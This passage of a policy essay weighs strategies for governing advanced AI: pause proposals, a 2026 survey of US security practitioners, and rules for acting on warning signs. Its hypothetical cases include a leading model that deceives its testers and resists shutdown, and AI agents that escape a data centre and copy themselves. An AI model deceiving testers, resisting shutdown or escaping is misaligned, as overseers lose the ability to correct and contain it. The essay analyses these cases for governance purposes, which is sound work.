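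The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and they seem to assume that a halt would work while allowing that the alternatives may fail. But a halt could fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent without a halt, 5 per cent with one that holds and 40 per cent with one that collapses into a secret race. Attempting a halt then reduces the risk only if its chance of holding is more than about 43 per cent. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their case depends on a halt being politically and technically feasible.

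Critics often say that stopping would help China. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from AEI, an American think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one if China stops too. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a forum post, argues instead that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent global tyranny more likely. Barnett and Scher partly concede this, rating the risk of lock-in as medium, but they think careful design and enforcement by several countries could reduce it.

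Others object that the treaty has no exit plan, or that AI might advance dangerously fast after a 30-year pause. A commenter on *New report*, a post about the treaty, replies that the treaty would create an international body to revise the rules, and that anyone able to control the pace of AI development could still choose a slow restart. This only partly answers the objections, because the body would also need a standard for deciding when to lift the halt.

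In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes" but warns that using them could concentrate power or help authoritarian states gain ground. Carlsmith also weighs the harm of delay. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence could remove both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks reductions of that size would be easy to achieve each year for several years, but perhaps not for decades. That supports a halt with regular reviews more than a halt that ends only when scientists are certain.

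### What security practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from a survey of American security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent were current or former government employees. The survey had more than 70 questions about AI's risks, timelines, military uses and governance.

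When respondents ranked the threats from AI, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39 per cent put people gradually ceding agency to AI there. Even so, their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. They disagreed widely about this, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15 to 75 per cent.

They were also divided over speed and safety, with 38 per cent wanting a balance, 32 per cent leaning towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. They rated testing as the most effective protection against catastrophe and international coordination as the least. Even so, 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons.

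Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10 million people by 2050, and to say how much risk they would accept. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their limit. But respondents chose from ranges, and only 45 per cent, about 25 people, chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Another 16 per cent chose the same range for both, so it is impossible to tell whether they thought the risk exceeded their limit.

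A survey like this can show what people who write threat assessments believe, and therefore which policies they might support, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The institute recruited through professional networks, which probably attracted people already interested in AI's dangers, and surveyed only Americans. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project. The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so practitioners might now rank loss of control higher.

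### Three hard cases

Three hypothetical emergencies show where the main strategies differ. In the first, a Chinese open-weight model proves able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In the second, America's best model deceives its testers and resists shutdown, while China is three months behind. In the third, the operators of a Chinese data centre report that their AI agents have escaped and are copying themselves to other computers.

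The table compares sabotage deterrence (MAIM), agreed pacing, resilience and staying ahead, the strategy Anthropic favours. For each strategy, it gives the likely advice to Washington and the goal that suffers.

| Strategy | Model helps make pathogens | Best model fails control tests | Rival reports a runaway system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage deterrence | Threaten the developer's next project. Misuse continues, because the copies remain | Disrupt China's project to gain time. Control suffers if both sides hide faults for fear of attack | Disable the data centre. Control suffers later, because rivals stop reporting accidents |
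| Agreed pacing | Offer China something for withholding similar models. The lead may shrink | Ask China to pause too. The lead suffers if China cheats | Stop similar work in both countries. The United States gives up a chance to extend its lead |
| Staying ahead | Use stronger closed models to develop treatments. Misuse gets worse if somebody steals them | Spend up to three months on repairs. Control suffers if they take longer | Carry on while China is busy. Control suffers, because agents can cross borders |
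| Resilience | Screen DNA orders, watch for outbreaks and stockpile equipment. Some misuse may happen first | Isolate the model and limit what it can do. The lead shrinks, because the model is less useful | Block the agents and repair the flaws they use. No goal suffers much, but this may not stop them all |

In the pathogen case, resilience should be the priority because it does most to protect people from copies of the model already in circulation, but much of it has to be in place beforehand. The survey's respondents expected AI to lower the barrier to attack faster than it strengthened defences. If they are right, the United States also needs an understanding with China about testing models for this skill before anyone publishes them. In return, it might have to allow China some chips or other trade, which would reduce the American lead.

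Keeping the lead is hardest if the control test fails. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", or slowing down while still ahead, and dropping out of the race. The United States could burn its lead for at most three months. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if one's own country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if a rival does. If the rival is certain to continue, going first looks safer. A failed test could reverse that conclusion, for instance by raising the risk of going first to 70 per cent.

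But China's next model may have the same fault, so the United States should share the test that revealed it and propose a joint pause, while companies keep selling older models that passed. If China refuses and the fault remains after three months, the United States should still not use its own model unless it can contain it, and should accept losing its lead, because a rival's progress doesn't make an uncontrollable model useful. The loss need not be permanent, since research on other models could continue.

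In the third case, both countries want the same thing for at least a few days. Sullivan (2026) argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither should race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks. Washington should help to trace and block the copies before it argues about blame. Disabling the data centre might help if its operators asked for it, but that would not stop copies that had already left. If American laboratories use similar methods, they should also stop the relevant work until engineers know the cause. They would lose little ground while the Chinese project was also stopped.

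Barnett and Scher want governments and AI companies to prepare emergency plans for rogue systems. Officials who reject a long halt could still support this, because it commits them only to acting in an emergency.

### Rules for deciding before the forecasts are settled

Officials do not need to agree on a forecast if every plausible forecast leads to the same decision. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10 per cent or more. Those respondents should all support a measure that is worth its cost if the chance is 10 per cent, even if they disagree about the exact figure. But they may disagree just as much about what the measure costs or how well it works.

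A related rule is to start with measures that help in most futures, such as protecting model weights, reporting incidents and preparing for epidemics. But these are the easiest measures to agree on, and a government may adopt them and then put off the harder choices. A measure that helps a little in every future may also be far too weak for the worst one.

Reversible steps let decision-makers change course as they learn more. For example, a developer can withhold a model's weights and publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Suppose that waiting three months costs $1 billion, and that testers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw in that time that would otherwise cause $40 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile because it prevents $2 billion of expected damage.

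Some measures are less reversible than they look. The US government can easily lift its chip export controls, but that would not undo the Chinese investment in chipmaking that the controls may have encouraged. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a rival uses the time to take the lead. Easily reversed policies have drawbacks too, because a promise that is easy to withdraw does little to reassure a rival, and companies cannot plan around rules that change every few months.

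Governments can also decide in advance what will make them act. No team in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' role-playing games chose to wait at the last step, and a rule written earlier might have helped them. Such a rule should specify the test, the work that must stop, who gives the order and what would allow the work to restart. The survey's respondents considered the lack of any process for acting on a warning a serious gap. Carlsmith would apply such standards at every new stage of development and adjust them if less careful projects were catching up.

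Triggers set in advance can be wrong. The hacking threshold in the June 2026 order, for instance, would miss a deceptive model that was bad at hacking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* favours cautious limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, but these limits also block some harmless and useful models. Companies and rivals may also evade any threshold they know about.

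Leaders will want the power to override a trigger that turns out to be mistaken, but they will be most tempted to use it when a rival is close, which is when the rule matters most. Requiring a second body to approve any override would make it harder to give in to that temptation, though false alarms would take longer to correct. The order to stop should need only one signature, because an escaped agent can copy itself many times while a second approval is pending.
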